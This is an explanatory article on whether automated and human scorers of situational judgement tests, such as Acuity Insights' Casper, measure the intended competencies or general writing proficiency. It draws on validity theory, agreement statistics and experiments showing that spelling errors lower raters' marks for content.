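# Construct validity in automated scoring: does a scorer measure the intended competency or general writing proficiency?

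## What does it mean to say that a scorer measures a competency?

Automated scoring is the use of software to mark written answers. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 program that predicted human raters' marks from surface features of essays such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Many newer systems use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and test makers now apply them to tests of much more than writing. Such uses raise the question of construct validity, which is the extent to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended ability. Any written test draws on writing ability to some degree, so a scorer may pick up how well a person writes along with the intended ability, or instead of it.

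A question from the Professional Skills Development test, sold by the Toronto company Acuity Insights, illustrates the problem. The test is a situational judgement test (SJT), which describes a work or social situation and asks what the test taker would do. Students type free-text answers of up to 200 words. In this scenario, which Acuity Insights' *Professional Skills Development Manual* (2026) prints in full, two close friends, Kendra and Alex, are co-leading a group project that counts for a large part of their grade. Kendra has already finalised the schedule, but Alex finds it too rigid because the group wants to discuss who does what. Kendra answers that they have run out of time, and Alex warns that they may lose the group's trust and that the friendship may suffer too. The student must say how the two could have collaborated better with their group to make a clear and realistic plan.

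The question targets collaboration, which Acuity Insights defines as working effectively with others by drawing on varied perspectives, sharing responsibilities and contributing to collective success. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, give a sample answer. It suggests sketching a rough timeline and then holding a short meeting to adjust it together, and it adds that Kendra's worry about deadlines and Alex's worry about trust are both fair. (Both researchers work for Acuity Insights.)

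A trained human rater judges such an answer against several criteria and gives it a mark from 1 to 5. A high mark requires signs of collaboration, such as a way of managing differences or resolving the conflict. Rating is looser on Casper, the company's older SJT for university admissions. Raters read a person's answers to a whole scenario together and give them one mark from 1 to 9, relative to the other answers they are reading. They have guidelines but no point-by-point rubric, because the company wants different kinds of good answer to be able to score well (Walsh, Ivan and colleagues, 2025, *Using LLMs to identify features of personal and professional skills*).

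The automated scorer for the Alex and Kendra question works in two steps. First, several LLM "judges" each assess whether, or to what extent, the answer shows one named feature. The test has 44 judges in total, and three to eight of them apply to each question. Second, a regression, a formula with a weight for each feature, converts their assessments into a score between 1 and 5, which was 4.6 for the sample answer. Acuity Insights chose the weights so that the scores would match those of human raters as closely as possible.

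The rater and the scorer both give the answer a number. If we say that number measures collaboration, we are making a claim about why this answer got 4.6 and another got 2.

### Constructs, and two ways to miss them

Nobody can observe collaboration directly in a typed paragraph. It is a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They argue that construct validation is necessary whenever no available measure is fully adequate to define the quality being tested. The investigator must then ask which constructs account for the differences in people's scores.

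In their example, scores on a test correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A tester who only wants to predict sweating doesn't need to explain the correlation, but one who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other explanations. The test might instead measure academic ambition, with ambitious students sweating more when they fail. The tester must then look for results that would differ depending on which explanation is right. For an SJT scorer, the obvious rival explanation is that it measures general writing proficiency, so people who write well get high marks whatever they propose that Alex and Kendra should do.

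Cronbach and Meehl also thought researchers should state a test's degree of validity as definitely as the evidence allows, and that it was a mistake to conclude that a test simply "is valid". Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, added that validity is a property of how people interpret scores and act on those interpretations, rather than of the test itself. The same SJT scores could be a poor measure of collaboration and a decent measure of something else.

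Messick named two major threats to construct validity. In construct underrepresentation, the assessment is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. A collaboration scorer that only checked whether an answer proposes a meeting would have this fault because it would miss whether the meeting gives the group any real say. In construct-irrelevant variance, the assessment is too broad, and score differences come partly from something other than the construct. Messick meant reliable differences, which recur each time a person takes the test, rather than random error, which doesn't consistently favour anyone. The two threats can occur together. A scorer that went by length alone would miss most of collaboration and also reward wordiness.

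Construct-irrelevant variance can make a score too low or too high. Suppose two students both have the idea in the sample answer, a rough timeline followed by a meeting to revise it. One writes in short, misspelt sentences. If the scorer lowers the mark because of the writing, the student has met what Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty, and the score is too low as a measure of collaboration. The other student writes fluently, and the scorer raises the mark for it. This is construct-irrelevant easiness, and the score is too high. Messick's examples concern the tasks rather than the marking (heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge, or a reading passage that some people already know), but the effect on the scores is the same.

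Messick calls the question of where a construct ends "tricky and contentious". For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but still belong to a broader construct of mathematical power. The boundary is also unclear for the SJT. Walsh and Ivan treat spelling, grammar, structure and organisation as irrelevant to it, yet the manual's umbrella definition of what the test measures includes the ability to "communicate responses" to dilemmas. That phrase need not cover spelling, but it could cover clarity. Whether a scorer is contaminated therefore depends on whether the given test should count writing quality, which has to be settled first.

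### What agreement with human raters can show

Developers usually check a scorer by comparing its marks with those of human raters, and they report the comparison in one of two ways.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1, a straight line predicts one score exactly from the other, while at 0 it gives no help. Correlation doesn't depend on whether the scores are equal, but kappa does. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would give, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. Most work on scoring uses quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as heavily as a 3 against a 4. If raters give four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a scorer gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 but the weighted kappa is only 0.71, because the scorer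 is always one point lower than the raters.

Acuity Insights reports kappas between 0.35 and 0.74 for its 30 questions, on answers held back from training. When it averages scores over the questions for each of the test's four skill areas, the correlations with human ratings are much higher, from 0.82 to 0.88, partly because errors on single questions tend to cancel out. The company presents these correlations as evidence of validity, alongside other kinds of evidence. But how much do these high correlations show about whether the scorer measures professional skills or good writing?

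As an invented example, suppose that competency and writing quality correlate at 0.6 among students. Suppose also that human ratings correlate at 0.84 with competency, and that the raters' errors are unrelated to writing quality. The table compares four scorers. The first measures competency perfectly, and the last measures only writing quality. Of the two between them, one measures an equal mix of competency and writing quality, and the other measures only competency but with random error.

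| What the scorer measures | Correlation with competency | Correlation with writing | Correlation with human raters | Change in score when only writing improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competency | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Equal mix of competency and writing | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Competency with random error | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Writing | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

(The last column is in standard deviations of the score, for an improvement of one standard deviation in writing.)

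Since the raters' errors are unrelated to anything the scorers measure, each scorer's correlation with the raters is 0.84 times its correlation with competency. The pure writing scorer correlates at 0.6 with competency, so its correlation with the raters is 0.84 × 0.6, or 0.50. The equal-mix scorer correlates at 0.89, which gives 0.75.

A scorer that uses no information about competency thus reaches 0.50, simply because good writers are often competent. The scorers in the two middle rows both agree with the raters at 0.75 and track competency equally well, but one makes random errors while the other's errors favour good writers. From agreement alone, a developer who knew that the ceiling was 0.84 could not tell whether the shortfall came from noise or bias.

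Checking whether scores correlate with writing quality does not settle the matter either, since even the perfect competency scorer correlates with writing at 0.60. Cronbach and Meehl describe a case where such a check works. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) must be irrelevant to creativity. The inference depends on that independence. If the construct and the contaminant are correlated in real people, the same calculation would wrongly count some of a perfect scorer's variance as irrelevant.

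The example also makes the optimistic assumption that good writing never sways the raters. Suppose instead that they give writing half as much weight as competency, and that their marks contain enough random error for the perfect competency scorer to agree with them at 0.78. The equal mix of competency and writing then agrees with them at 0.80. A developer who chose the scorer with the higher agreement would pick the wrong one, and a developer who fitted a formula to the raters' marks would also be fitting their preference for good writing.

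Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that the measure used to check a test is sometimes no more valid than the test. They imagine a test of "compulsive rigidity" that treats counting the dots in a figure as a sign of rigidity, and they check it against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Dot-counting may be as good a sample of rigidity as blotter-straightening, they write, and if the test and the ratings agree, one should conclude that both pick up some common factor. For the SJT scorer, that factor could be competency, writing proficiency or a blend of them. A test can even come to be trusted more than the measure first used to validate it. Binet's intelligence scale first won acceptance because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgements, but by 1955 psychologists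 faced with a high score and three complaining teachers would look for what had distorted the teachers' view.

Human marks can also be too noisy to judge a scorer against. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that human markers hardly agreed on which essays were better in a set of short essays, with an average rank correlation of 0.054. Giving the LLMs exemplars brought their average mark closer to the human average, but their agreement with the human ranking stayed indistinguishable from zero. In such cases, closer marks may show only that the LLM is marking near the middle of the human range.

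### Measuring a change in scores

A developer could infer bias from the scorers' correlations with writing, 0.89 for the biased one and 0.54 for the noisy one, only by knowing how closely competency and writing go together among the students. That is hard to find out without a good measure of competency. The developer can interpret the last column of the table without this knowledge. It shows how much the scores change when someone improves the writing in the same answers but leaves the content alone, and a scorer that ignores writing shows no change. Researchers usually report the result as Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by a standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, although Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*,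 calls these values arbitrary and warns against applying them rigidly.

When the same answers are scored twice, d can be calculated using either the standard deviation of the scores or the standard deviation of the changes in each answer's score. In an example from Lakens, two films have average ratings of 8.7 and 7.7. Dividing the one-point difference by the standard deviation of the ratings gives a d of 1.13. If the same ten people rated both films, dividing by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings gives 1.50.

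The gap can grow far beyond that. For two sets of scores with equal spread, the standard deviation of the changes is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the two sets (Caldwell and Vigotsky, 2020, *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science*). At r = 0.5, the two versions of d are the same. Rescored answers will often correlate much more strongly, since a good answer tends to stay good after light editing. At r = 0.95, the version based on changes is more than three times as large, so a d of 0.10 becomes 0.32. If every answer lost exactly a tenth of a point, the changes would have no spread and this d would be infinite, even though students would hardly notice the loss.

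To judge whether writing quality distorts scores, it is usually better to divide the average change in score by the spread of scores, because the result shows how far a change in writing moves a student relative to other students. Dividing by the spread of the changes shows how consistent the change is. Walsh and Ivan appear to have used the spread of scores, although they call their figures "paired" Cohen's d, which might suggest the spread of the changes. In their simplest set of rewrites, the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.89. The original scores had a standard deviation of 1.17, and 0.22 divided by 1.17 is 0.19, the effect size they report.

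Even this version depends on which answers the study includes. Walsh and Ivan sampled roughly evenly from the weakest answers to the strongest, which tends to widen the spread of scores and so shrink d. Caldwell and Vigotsky advise reading effects in their raw units where possible, and here the effect is about a fifth of a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

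## When is writing quality part of what a test measures?

Whether spelling and grammar are relevant to a score depends on what the test maker says the score should mean. If only the writing gets worse, marks should fall in a test of written English but not in a test of collaboration, and a scorer that does otherwise is a faulty measure.

Here is an invented answer to the question about Kendra and Alex. The student has thought about the problem but makes many mistakes in English.

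> They shoud make the plan togehter. Kendra can bring her shedule but only like first try, and evrybody say what part he want and if the date is ok. Alex is right, group will not trust if nobody ask them. But Kendra also right, time is short. So meeting is 20 minute, then they decide and stop changing.

Suppose the student wrote this for the Duolingo English Test, an online exam people take to prove their English to universities. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026) lists four criteria for writing tasks: content, discourse coherence, grammar and lexis (vocabulary). On its blog, Duolingo explains that content is about whether the response is relevant and well developed, and coherence is about whether it is organised and easy to follow. The answer does reasonably well on both. It should lose marks for grammar, because verb endings and articles are missing throughout, and for its basic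 vocabulary. These deductions are appropriate because a university that asks for an English score wants to know about such weaknesses.

As an SJT answer, the same paragraph deserves a high mark, because its mistakes don't change the substance of the response. The test taker brings the group into the decision, lets people choose their share of the work, takes both friends' worries seriously and deals with the shortage of time.

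A second student might advise Kendra, in flawless prose, to impose the schedule and tell Alex to stop complaining. This student should get a low mark on the SJT but could do very well on the English test, because bad advice can still be relevant and well developed.

### What language tests count

Duolingo trained its automated writing scorer on thousands of answers that human examiners had already marked. The scorer analyses many features of the language, which the company describes as clues to overall ability. Spelling also matters in a reading task, where the test taker restores the missing letters in a short text in which every other word has lost its second half. In its technical manual, Duolingo (2025) links this task to several skills, including the control of spelling and punctuation. A misspelling such as "shedule" is therefore evidence about the construct, just as a wrong sum is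 in an arithmetic test.

A language test's automated scorer can still measure too few of the intended skills. IELTS, the organisation behind another English test, advises that scoring features should represent what the test aims to measure and what trained examiners assess. It also lists organisation and the development of ideas among the skills that automated markers have trouble evaluating, and a scorer that only counted errors would miss both.

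Even two English tests can differ in what they should count. Cushing (2025), in *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, published by TOEFL's maker, ETS, compared Duolingo's exam with the TOEFL iBT. It found that both provide evidence of general proficiency, but that the TOEFL is more academic. For example, TOEFL test takers must combine information from several texts when they speak and write. That skill is part of the construct of academic English, but a test of everyday English could reasonably leave it out.

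Essays that test thinking are a harder case. On the essay in the ACT, an American college admissions test, human raters give separate marks from 1 to 6 for ideas and analysis, development, organisation, and language use and conventions, so a student with good ideas and poor grammar can score high on the first and low on the last. Organisation is harder to separate from thinking than spelling is, because some of what looks like good organisation is good thinking. In an argument, a word like "because" or "although" expresses part of the reasoning, and a reader who finds the steps in the wrong order may not be able to tell whether the conclusion follows.

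Separate marks show what each score should mean, but they don't guarantee that an automated scorer measures four separate things. Wood, Nam and Li (2026), in *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report*, describe the software that ACT uses alongside human raters. It computes the same 39 writing features for every essay, and four statistical models convert those features into the four marks. On 5,128 essays, written to prompts not used in training, its weighted kappa with the first human rater was 0.85 for ideas and 0.82 for language use. Two human raters agreed with each other slightly less, at 0.83 and 0.81. Grammar may or may not affect the software's mark for ideas, since each model can weight the shared features differently. The high kappa doesn't settle this, because students with good ideas may also tend to write well, so a model that relied partly on grammar could still agree closely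 with human raters.

### What situational judgement tests claim to measure

In *Situational judgment tests*, Whetzel and McDaniel (2009) argue that a situational judgment test (SJT) is a method of testing, like an interview, and can measure many different constructs. We therefore can't tell whether writing is relevant to an SJT from the format alone, and need to know what the test maker claims it measures. Acuity Insights describes Casper as a test of social intelligence and professionalism. Walsh and colleagues list its competencies as collaboration, communication, empathy, ethics, fairness, motivation, problem solving, resilience and self-awareness, and argue that coherence, grammar and organisation have "no direct link with most constructs assessed by SJTs".

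In one Casper scenario, a manager called Gary spends working hours on his phone and takes credit for his team's efforts, and the applicant, as a member of the team, has to say how they would handle this. Most people would talk to someone. The typed answer only describes that conversation, so its grammar is weak evidence of how the conversation would go. If the question asked instead for the email the applicant would send to Gary, the tone and clarity of the writing would be part of the behaviour being assessed.

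What SJT scores correlate with depends on what the test asks people to do. Whetzel and McDaniel report a 2007 meta-analysis by McDaniel and colleagues, which pooled correlations between SJTs and tests of cognitive ability and personality. SJTs that asked people to pick or rate the best response correlated at 0.32 with cognitive ability on average, compared with 0.17 for SJTs that asked people what they would be likely to do. The second kind correlated more strongly with the personality traits of agreeableness (0.33 versus 0.17) and conscientiousness (0.30 versus 0.21).

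The two kinds of test might also have differed in content, so the researchers separately analysed eight studies that used the same items with both instructions. Changing the instructions alone changed what the scores measured. When people had to identify the best response, their scores still correlated more with cognitive ability (0.28 against 0.17) and less with conscientiousness (0.21 against 0.33).

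Walsh and colleagues cite this meta-analysis as evidence that multiple-choice SJTs relate more to cognitive ability, and open-response SJTs more to personal and professional skills. They misread it, because it compared instructions, not response formats. It bears on open-response tests only indirectly, because these tests more often ask people what they would do, as Iqbal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating factors that impact scoring an open response situational judgment test*. To find out how typing an answer affects scores, researchers have to vary the response format.

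### Reading and writing as obstacles

A situational judgment test (SJT) can make language demands both in the situations people must read and in the answers they must write. *Video-Based Versus Paper-and-Pencil Method of Assessment in Situational Judgment Tests* (Chan and Schmitt, 1997) examined the reading demands by comparing a paper SJT with a video version among 241 psychology undergraduates, 113 of them Black and 128 White. The gap between the two groups' scores was substantially smaller on video. Chan and Schmitt attributed the change to reading comprehension and to face validity, meaning how suitable the test seemed to the people taking it.

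The comparison is especially useful because both versions had the same content. *Strategies for dealing with the diversity-validity dilemma in personnel selection* (De Soete, Lievens and Druart, 2013) notes that other studies also found smaller gaps with more lifelike presentation but did not hold the content constant. In Messick's terms, at least some of the extra gap on paper looks like construct-irrelevant difficulty.

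Whetzel and McDaniel also describe a 2006 study by Lievens and Sackett in which the test format affected how well scores predicted behaviour. In a high-stakes setting, 1,159 people took a video SJT of interpersonal and communication skills, and 1,750 took a written version with the same content. The video scores correlated less with cognitive ability (0.11 against 0.18) and much more with interpersonal outcomes (0.34 against 0.08). Video may have improved prediction by removing the reading or by adding faces and voices to interpret, but the comparison can't separate the two effects.

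Lievens, Sackett and colleagues (2019), in *Constructed response formats and their effects on minority-majority differences and validity*, compared ways of answering the same test. Their first experiment involved 274 job seekers in Belgium, 88 of them from immigrant backgrounds. All took the same situational judgment test (SJT) about problems at work. About half were randomly assigned to choose the best of five options, while the others typed the best response they could think of.

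In the second experiment, 269 Belgian government employees, 100 of them from immigrant backgrounds, watched 16 filmed scenes. Each person typed responses to eight scenes and spoke their responses to the other eight into a webcam. Trained assessors rated the typed and filmed responses for interpersonal skill on a scale from 1 to 5. Assessors also rated transcripts of the filmed responses.

| How people answered | Gap in favour of natives (d) | Correlation with cognitive ability |
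|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: multiple choice | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Experiment 1: typed | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Experiment 2: typed | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Experiment 2: webcam | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Experiment 2: transcript of webcam answer | 0.30 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, people less fluent in Dutch lagged further behind others on the multiple-choice test than when they had to type their answers in Dutch. The multiple-choice gap was more than three times as large, a pattern Lievens and colleagues had predicted. A multiple-choice test requires people to read every option and compare small differences between them, while someone who types an answer can start once they have understood the situation. Typing an answer may therefore have required less language work overall than choosing one.

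In the second experiment, the gap was 0.09 when people spoke and 0.41 when they typed. Writing may have been harder for the immigrant group, only 27 per cent of whom spoke Dutch at home, but that doesn't explain why the gap was already 0.30 when assessors read transcripts of the spoken answers instead of watching them. The transcript gap was not significantly different from the typed one, and the rise from 0.09 to 0.30 is about two-thirds of the total increase.

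Lievens and colleagues suspect that assessors who could see a person's ethnicity applied a different standard or tried not to be prejudiced. Another possible explanation is that transcripts remove spelling and typing but keep grammar and vocabulary, while also removing the voice and gestures that might have made up for weak grammar or vocabulary. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, so it would be wrong to treat the difference between 0.09 and 0.41 as the size of a writing penalty.

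The researchers had colleagues' ratings of interpersonal performance for 193 of the employees. Typed, filmed and transcribed answers all correlated with these ratings at 0.15 or 0.16, so the wider gap between the two groups on the typed version did not come with better prediction. Some of that gap may still be relevant to the construct, because the groups also differed in job experience, for example, with averages of 5.9 and 12.5 years.

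Better scoring can remove only some of these obstacles. If a student spends most of the allotted time searching for words and writes down only half of a good plan, even a scorer that completely ignores grammar can mark only that half.

### When the test includes communication

The most serious objection to excluding writing quality from scores is that communication is one of Casper's competencies. On this view, a muddled answer is a failure to communicate, so a rater who marks it down is measuring an intended competency.

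However, the communication tested in these scenarios is mostly between the people in them. The invented answer above shows some skill at it, because Kendra presents the schedule as a first attempt and makes sure that everyone is heard. A beautifully written answer could have Kendra announce the plan and ignore the replies. Typing to a stranger under time pressure is also not a very close substitute for talking to a colleague. In the second Belgian experiment, the same people's typed and filmed scores correlated at only 0.46, although rating error and the use of different scenes for the two formats must have lowered the correlation somewhat.

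Even if clear prose counts as communication, communication is only one of the nine competencies Casper tests. Casper raters give a single mark for a whole scenario, so any credit for prose would also raise marks on scenarios that are mainly about empathy or fairness. A test maker who wants writing to count could score it separately, as ACT does.

The objection is stronger for clarity. Iqbal and colleagues, who work for Acuity Insights, listed 13 factors that might affect Casper scores. They classed nine as relevant to the construct and four as irrelevant. The irrelevant factors concerned language or the applicant's appearance on video, and included the flow and cohesion of an answer. Yet one of the relevant features that Walsh and colleagues took from this work is whether an answer is "vague or unclear".

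That label can cover both vague ideas and poor writing. "They should communicate better" is grammatical but vague as a plan, whereas "Kendra also right, time is short" is ungrammatical but clear. A rater who objects to the first is judging the student's ideas, while one who objects to a tangled sentence may be judging the writing. When two researchers independently classified 162 Casper responses, their weighted kappa for this feature was 0.36, compared with 0.51 to 0.79 for the other six features. The double meaning may be one reason for the low agreement, though Walsh and colleagues did not test that.

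### Being understood and earning marks

Raters can't give credit for an idea they can't understand, so every written test requires some minimum standard of writing, and an answer below it deserves a low mark. Above that minimum, better writing should keep raising the mark on an English test but should not affect the mark on a situational judgment test (SJT).

English tests similarly set a minimum standard for content. Duolingo gives very low scores to answers that are off topic, contain little meaningful language or rely heavily on repetition, because they don't show what a person can do in English. Above that minimum, content earns marks only for relevance and development. The student who wants Kendra to overrule the group has met the requirement.

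In their first experiment, Lievens and colleagues marked an SJT so that writing mattered only up to the minimum. Coders sorted the typed answers and the multiple-choice options into clusters that proposed the same kind of action, such as asking colleagues for help. Four employment coaches then rated how effective each cluster was. Every answer received its cluster's rating, so a misspelt answer about asking colleagues for help got the same mark as an elegant one. Bad writing could lower a mark only if it led a coder to put the answer in the wrong cluster. Two coders who sorted the same 30 people's answers agreed closely.

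The drawback is that this procedure ignores people's reasons. Casper invites applicants to justify what they would do, and Walsh and colleagues count the quality of the justification as relevant to the construct. An applicant needs little grammar to write "I would talk to Gary in private", but much more language to explain why a private talk is fairer to Gary and what they would do if he denied everything. A test that rewards careful reasoning therefore requires better writing than one that rewards only the choice of action, and people who struggle with the language will more often fall short.

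Small errors can also matter a great deal when they obscure the point being scored. In the invented answer, "only like first try" is poor English, but it makes clear that the group can change Kendra's schedule. If the student had written "Kendra bring shedule and evrybody say ok" instead, a rater could not tell whether the group could change the schedule or only approve it. That distinction separates a collaborative answer from a weak one, so a lower mark would be fair.

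## Do human raters keep writing quality out of their scores?

Developers usually train a scorer on human marks and then test it against more marks from the same pool of raters. Walsh and Ivan did this with 26,571 answers from 910 students. If raters mark down badly written answers, a scorer trained on their marks can learn to do the same, and this will raise its measured accuracy.

If some raters are harsh and others lenient, and answers go to them at random, a scorer trained on all their marks learns something like the average. But if most raters dislike bad spelling, that bias won't average out, however many answers they mark.

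Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, used data from a large writing assessment to study how raters' faults affect automated scorers. They concluded that a scorer may reproduce faults such as severity (marking everyone low) and centrality (crowding marks into the middle of the scale) if its training marks contain them. They also noted that researchers rarely examine the quality of those marks. Penalising writing mistakes is a different fault, but a scorer could learn it in the same way if it can detect the mistakes or something correlated with them.

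### How people mark Casper

Casper is a useful test case because its publisher, Acuity Insights, tries to keep spelling and grammar out of the marks. The company says that trained human raters give every mark, without AI. Raters see no personal information except what the answer contains. The company averages their marks and reports how each applicant compares with others who took the same test. Applicants get only one overall score, because situational judgment tests cannot reliably distinguish characteristics such as empathy and resilience, according to *Measuring personal characteristics in applicants to German medical schools*, which describes a German pilot of the test.

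Acuity Insights told applicants in *Why spelling mistakes don't impact your score* (2020) that it trains raters to ignore spelling mistakes and accept bullet points, as long as the answer is legible and makes sense. At the time, applicants had five minutes to answer three questions about each scenario, and the company advised them not to spend that time fixing minor mistakes. In its current guidance, the company still says that raters focus on substance rather than grammar or spelling, although it lists communication among the things they assess.

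A different rater marks each scenario. The company says this prevents the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone affects their judgements of separate qualities. It does stop a poor first answer from affecting the marks for later scenarios, but it can't stop the spelling in an answer from affecting the mark for that answer. Someone who spells badly will probably do so in every scenario, so if raters tend to penalise bad spelling, the average mark will be too low as well.

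### What goes with a high mark

*Evaluating factors that impact scoring an open response situational judgment test*, published by Iqbal and colleagues in January 2025, reports two studies of what Casper's raters respond to. The first used 160 answers, 81 typed and 79 on video, to six scenarios from a US test held in June 2022. For each scenario and each mark from 1 to 9, the team randomly selected one short, one medium and one long answer. Three researchers coded the answers for 13 factors, and the team calculated how strongly each factor was associated with the raters' marks.

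| Factor | Correlation with mark, typed | Correlation with mark, video |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of justification | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Use of the scenario's context | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Showing the competencies the scenario targets | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Considering more perspectives | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Insightful or unusual ideas | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Vague rationale | −0.41 | −0.48 |
| Grammatical errors | not significant | not significant |
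| Phrases from coaching materials | not significant | not significant |

The team classed four factors as irrelevant to the construct, and the last two rows show two of them. The other two, informal appearance and long pauses or hesitations, applied only to video. Applicants who hesitated noticeably had much lower odds of a high mark.

These results suggest that raters mostly reward what they are supposed to. They are weaker evidence that raters ignore grammar, because 81 typed answers are too few to rule out a modest penalty for errors. If the true correlation between errors and marks were −0.2, a sample of that size would fail to show it more than half the time. The video answers add little evidence, because noticeable grammatical errors appeared in less than 5 per cent of the data.

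The researchers took equal numbers of answers at every mark, so their sample had more very good and very bad answers than a typical test would produce. This tends to strengthen correlations such as the 0.62 for justification. They sorted answers into short, medium and long separately within each mark, so a "short" answer with a high mark could still be longer than a "short" answer with a low one. This varied the lengths but did not remove any link between length and marks, and the researchers did not test length as an irrelevant factor.

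A correlation also can't separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of whatever goes with them. An applicant who follows the company's advice and spends all five minutes on content may leave more typing mistakes but also give fuller reasons. If raters penalised the mistakes and rewarded the reasons, the two effects could cancel out.

Phrases from coaching materials did correlate with marks in one analysis. Unofficial preparation guides recommend lines such as "I would approach my colleague in a non-confrontational manner". Typed answers with phrases of this kind had 4.42 times the odds of a high mark (7 to 9). For example, if a third of the answers without such a phrase got a high mark, about 69 per cent of the answers with one would.

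That would be a large advantage, but the evidence for it is thin. The p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had fitted dozens of similar models, and about one in twenty would pass that threshold by chance even if no factor mattered. When they repeated the analysis on 81 typed answers from an Australian test, none of the irrelevant factors was significantly linked to marks.

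Iqbal and colleagues suspect that the phrases are a sign of preparation. In their earlier work, applicants who used third-party materials scored better than those who didn't prepare, but worse than those who used official materials. The phrases themselves may therefore not raise scores. A more direct test is to add them to answers that lack them, as Walsh and Ivan later did with their automated scorer.

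### What raters notice

In the second study, 23 Casper raters from the US and Canada thought aloud while marking answers. They talked most about whether an answer showed the competencies. Language came up only when they gave low or average marks. Raters described some low-scoring answers as hard to understand, incoherent, condescending or robotic. They mentioned rehearsed phrases in both low and average answers. One rater said of these phrases, "it's not really annoying, but it's not original and unique".

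The phrases were associated with high marks in one study and with low or average marks in the other. Both findings could be right if raters give no credit for the phrases themselves, but strong applicants use them and then explain what they would do. Several raters objected to answers that offered only the phrases, which is a complaint about content.

The only evidence on coherence comes from the raters' comments, because none of the four irrelevant factors in the first study covered it. This evidence is hard to interpret, since a low mark for an incoherent answer is fair if the rater could not make out the plan but unfair if the rater marked it down for being tiring to read.

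Grammar may have influenced the raters even though they didn't mention it. They knew they had been trained not to penalise it, and researchers from the company were listening. They had also volunteered, so they may have been unusually comfortable with the guidelines, as Iqbal and colleagues point out. People don't always know what sways them, and a rater who finds an argument less convincing because it is full of misspellings may say only that the argument is unconvincing.

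All four researchers work for Acuity Insights, which also paid for the research. They published the less flattering results about coherence and rehearsed phrases, but the company's online summary of the paper, *How Open-Response SJTs Reflect Nuances of Social Intelligence and Professionalism*, mentions neither. It lists seven things that Casper scores may reflect, all relevant to the construct.

### The same text with more mistakes

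Experimenters can avoid many of these problems by giving raters the same text with and without mistakes. If the marks for content differ, the mistakes must have caused the difference.

Jansen and colleagues (2021) describe experiments from the 1960s in which Scannell and Marshall asked raters to judge a history essay on its content alone. The versions of the essay differed only in spelling, punctuation and grammar. Those with more than three spelling errors per 100 words got lower marks than those with three or fewer. In a 2010 study by Rezaei and Lovorn, mistakes again lowered the marks, even though the raters had explicit instructions to assess only content.

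Jansen and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 51 trainee English teachers each marked four essays by secondary school students learning English. The researchers prepared two versions of every essay, one with a single spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and the other with seven, which matched the range in the students' real work. The trainees gave each essay an overall mark, then rated it from 1 to 4 on seven separate scales.

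| Scale | Few errors | Many errors | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | 3.18 | 1.78 | 2.52 |
| Grammar | 2.82 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| Vocabulary | 2.74 | 2.31 | 0.86 |
| Overall task completion | 2.73 | 2.44 | 0.67 |
| Organisation of paragraphs | 2.78 | 2.46 | 0.57 |
| Support of arguments | 2.84 | 2.64 | 0.40 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 2.72 | 2.55 | 0.29 |

(The effect sizes here follow from the published averages and standard deviations. The paper itself prints 0.32 for support of arguments, and has the values for grammar and vocabulary the other way round.)

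The trainees had a separate scale for spelling, so only the first row should have changed, but bad spelling also lowered most of their other marks. The drop for support of arguments was barely statistically significant, and the drop for the introduction and conclusion was not significant. Jansen and colleagues suggest that raters can judge an introduction and conclusion more independently because they only need to look at two places in the essay.

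The row on support of arguments is the most relevant to an SJT, since Casper's raters also judge how well people justify what they would do. A d of 0.40 between two groups of equal size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. Casper's raters could therefore have a bias this large, and the study of 81 typed answers would probably have missed it.

Presentation can affect marks for ideas in other ways too. Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, pooled experiments in which raters judged the ideas in more and less legible copies of the same composition. The legible copies scored a standard deviation higher. Typing removes this problem but may make mistakes easier to see. Russell and Tao (2004), in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, investigated this possibility after earlier researchers had found that the same essays scored higher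 in handwriting than in type.

SJT answers are much shorter than school essays, and a few mistakes may affect how people read a short text. Witchel, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties*, asked 100 people to rate the content of 27 health forum posts of about 100 words each, some with planted typing errors. Each error, including the first, lowered readers' trust in a post by about the same amount. However, these readers had no training as raters, and finding a medical post less trustworthy is not the same as giving a plan a lower mark.

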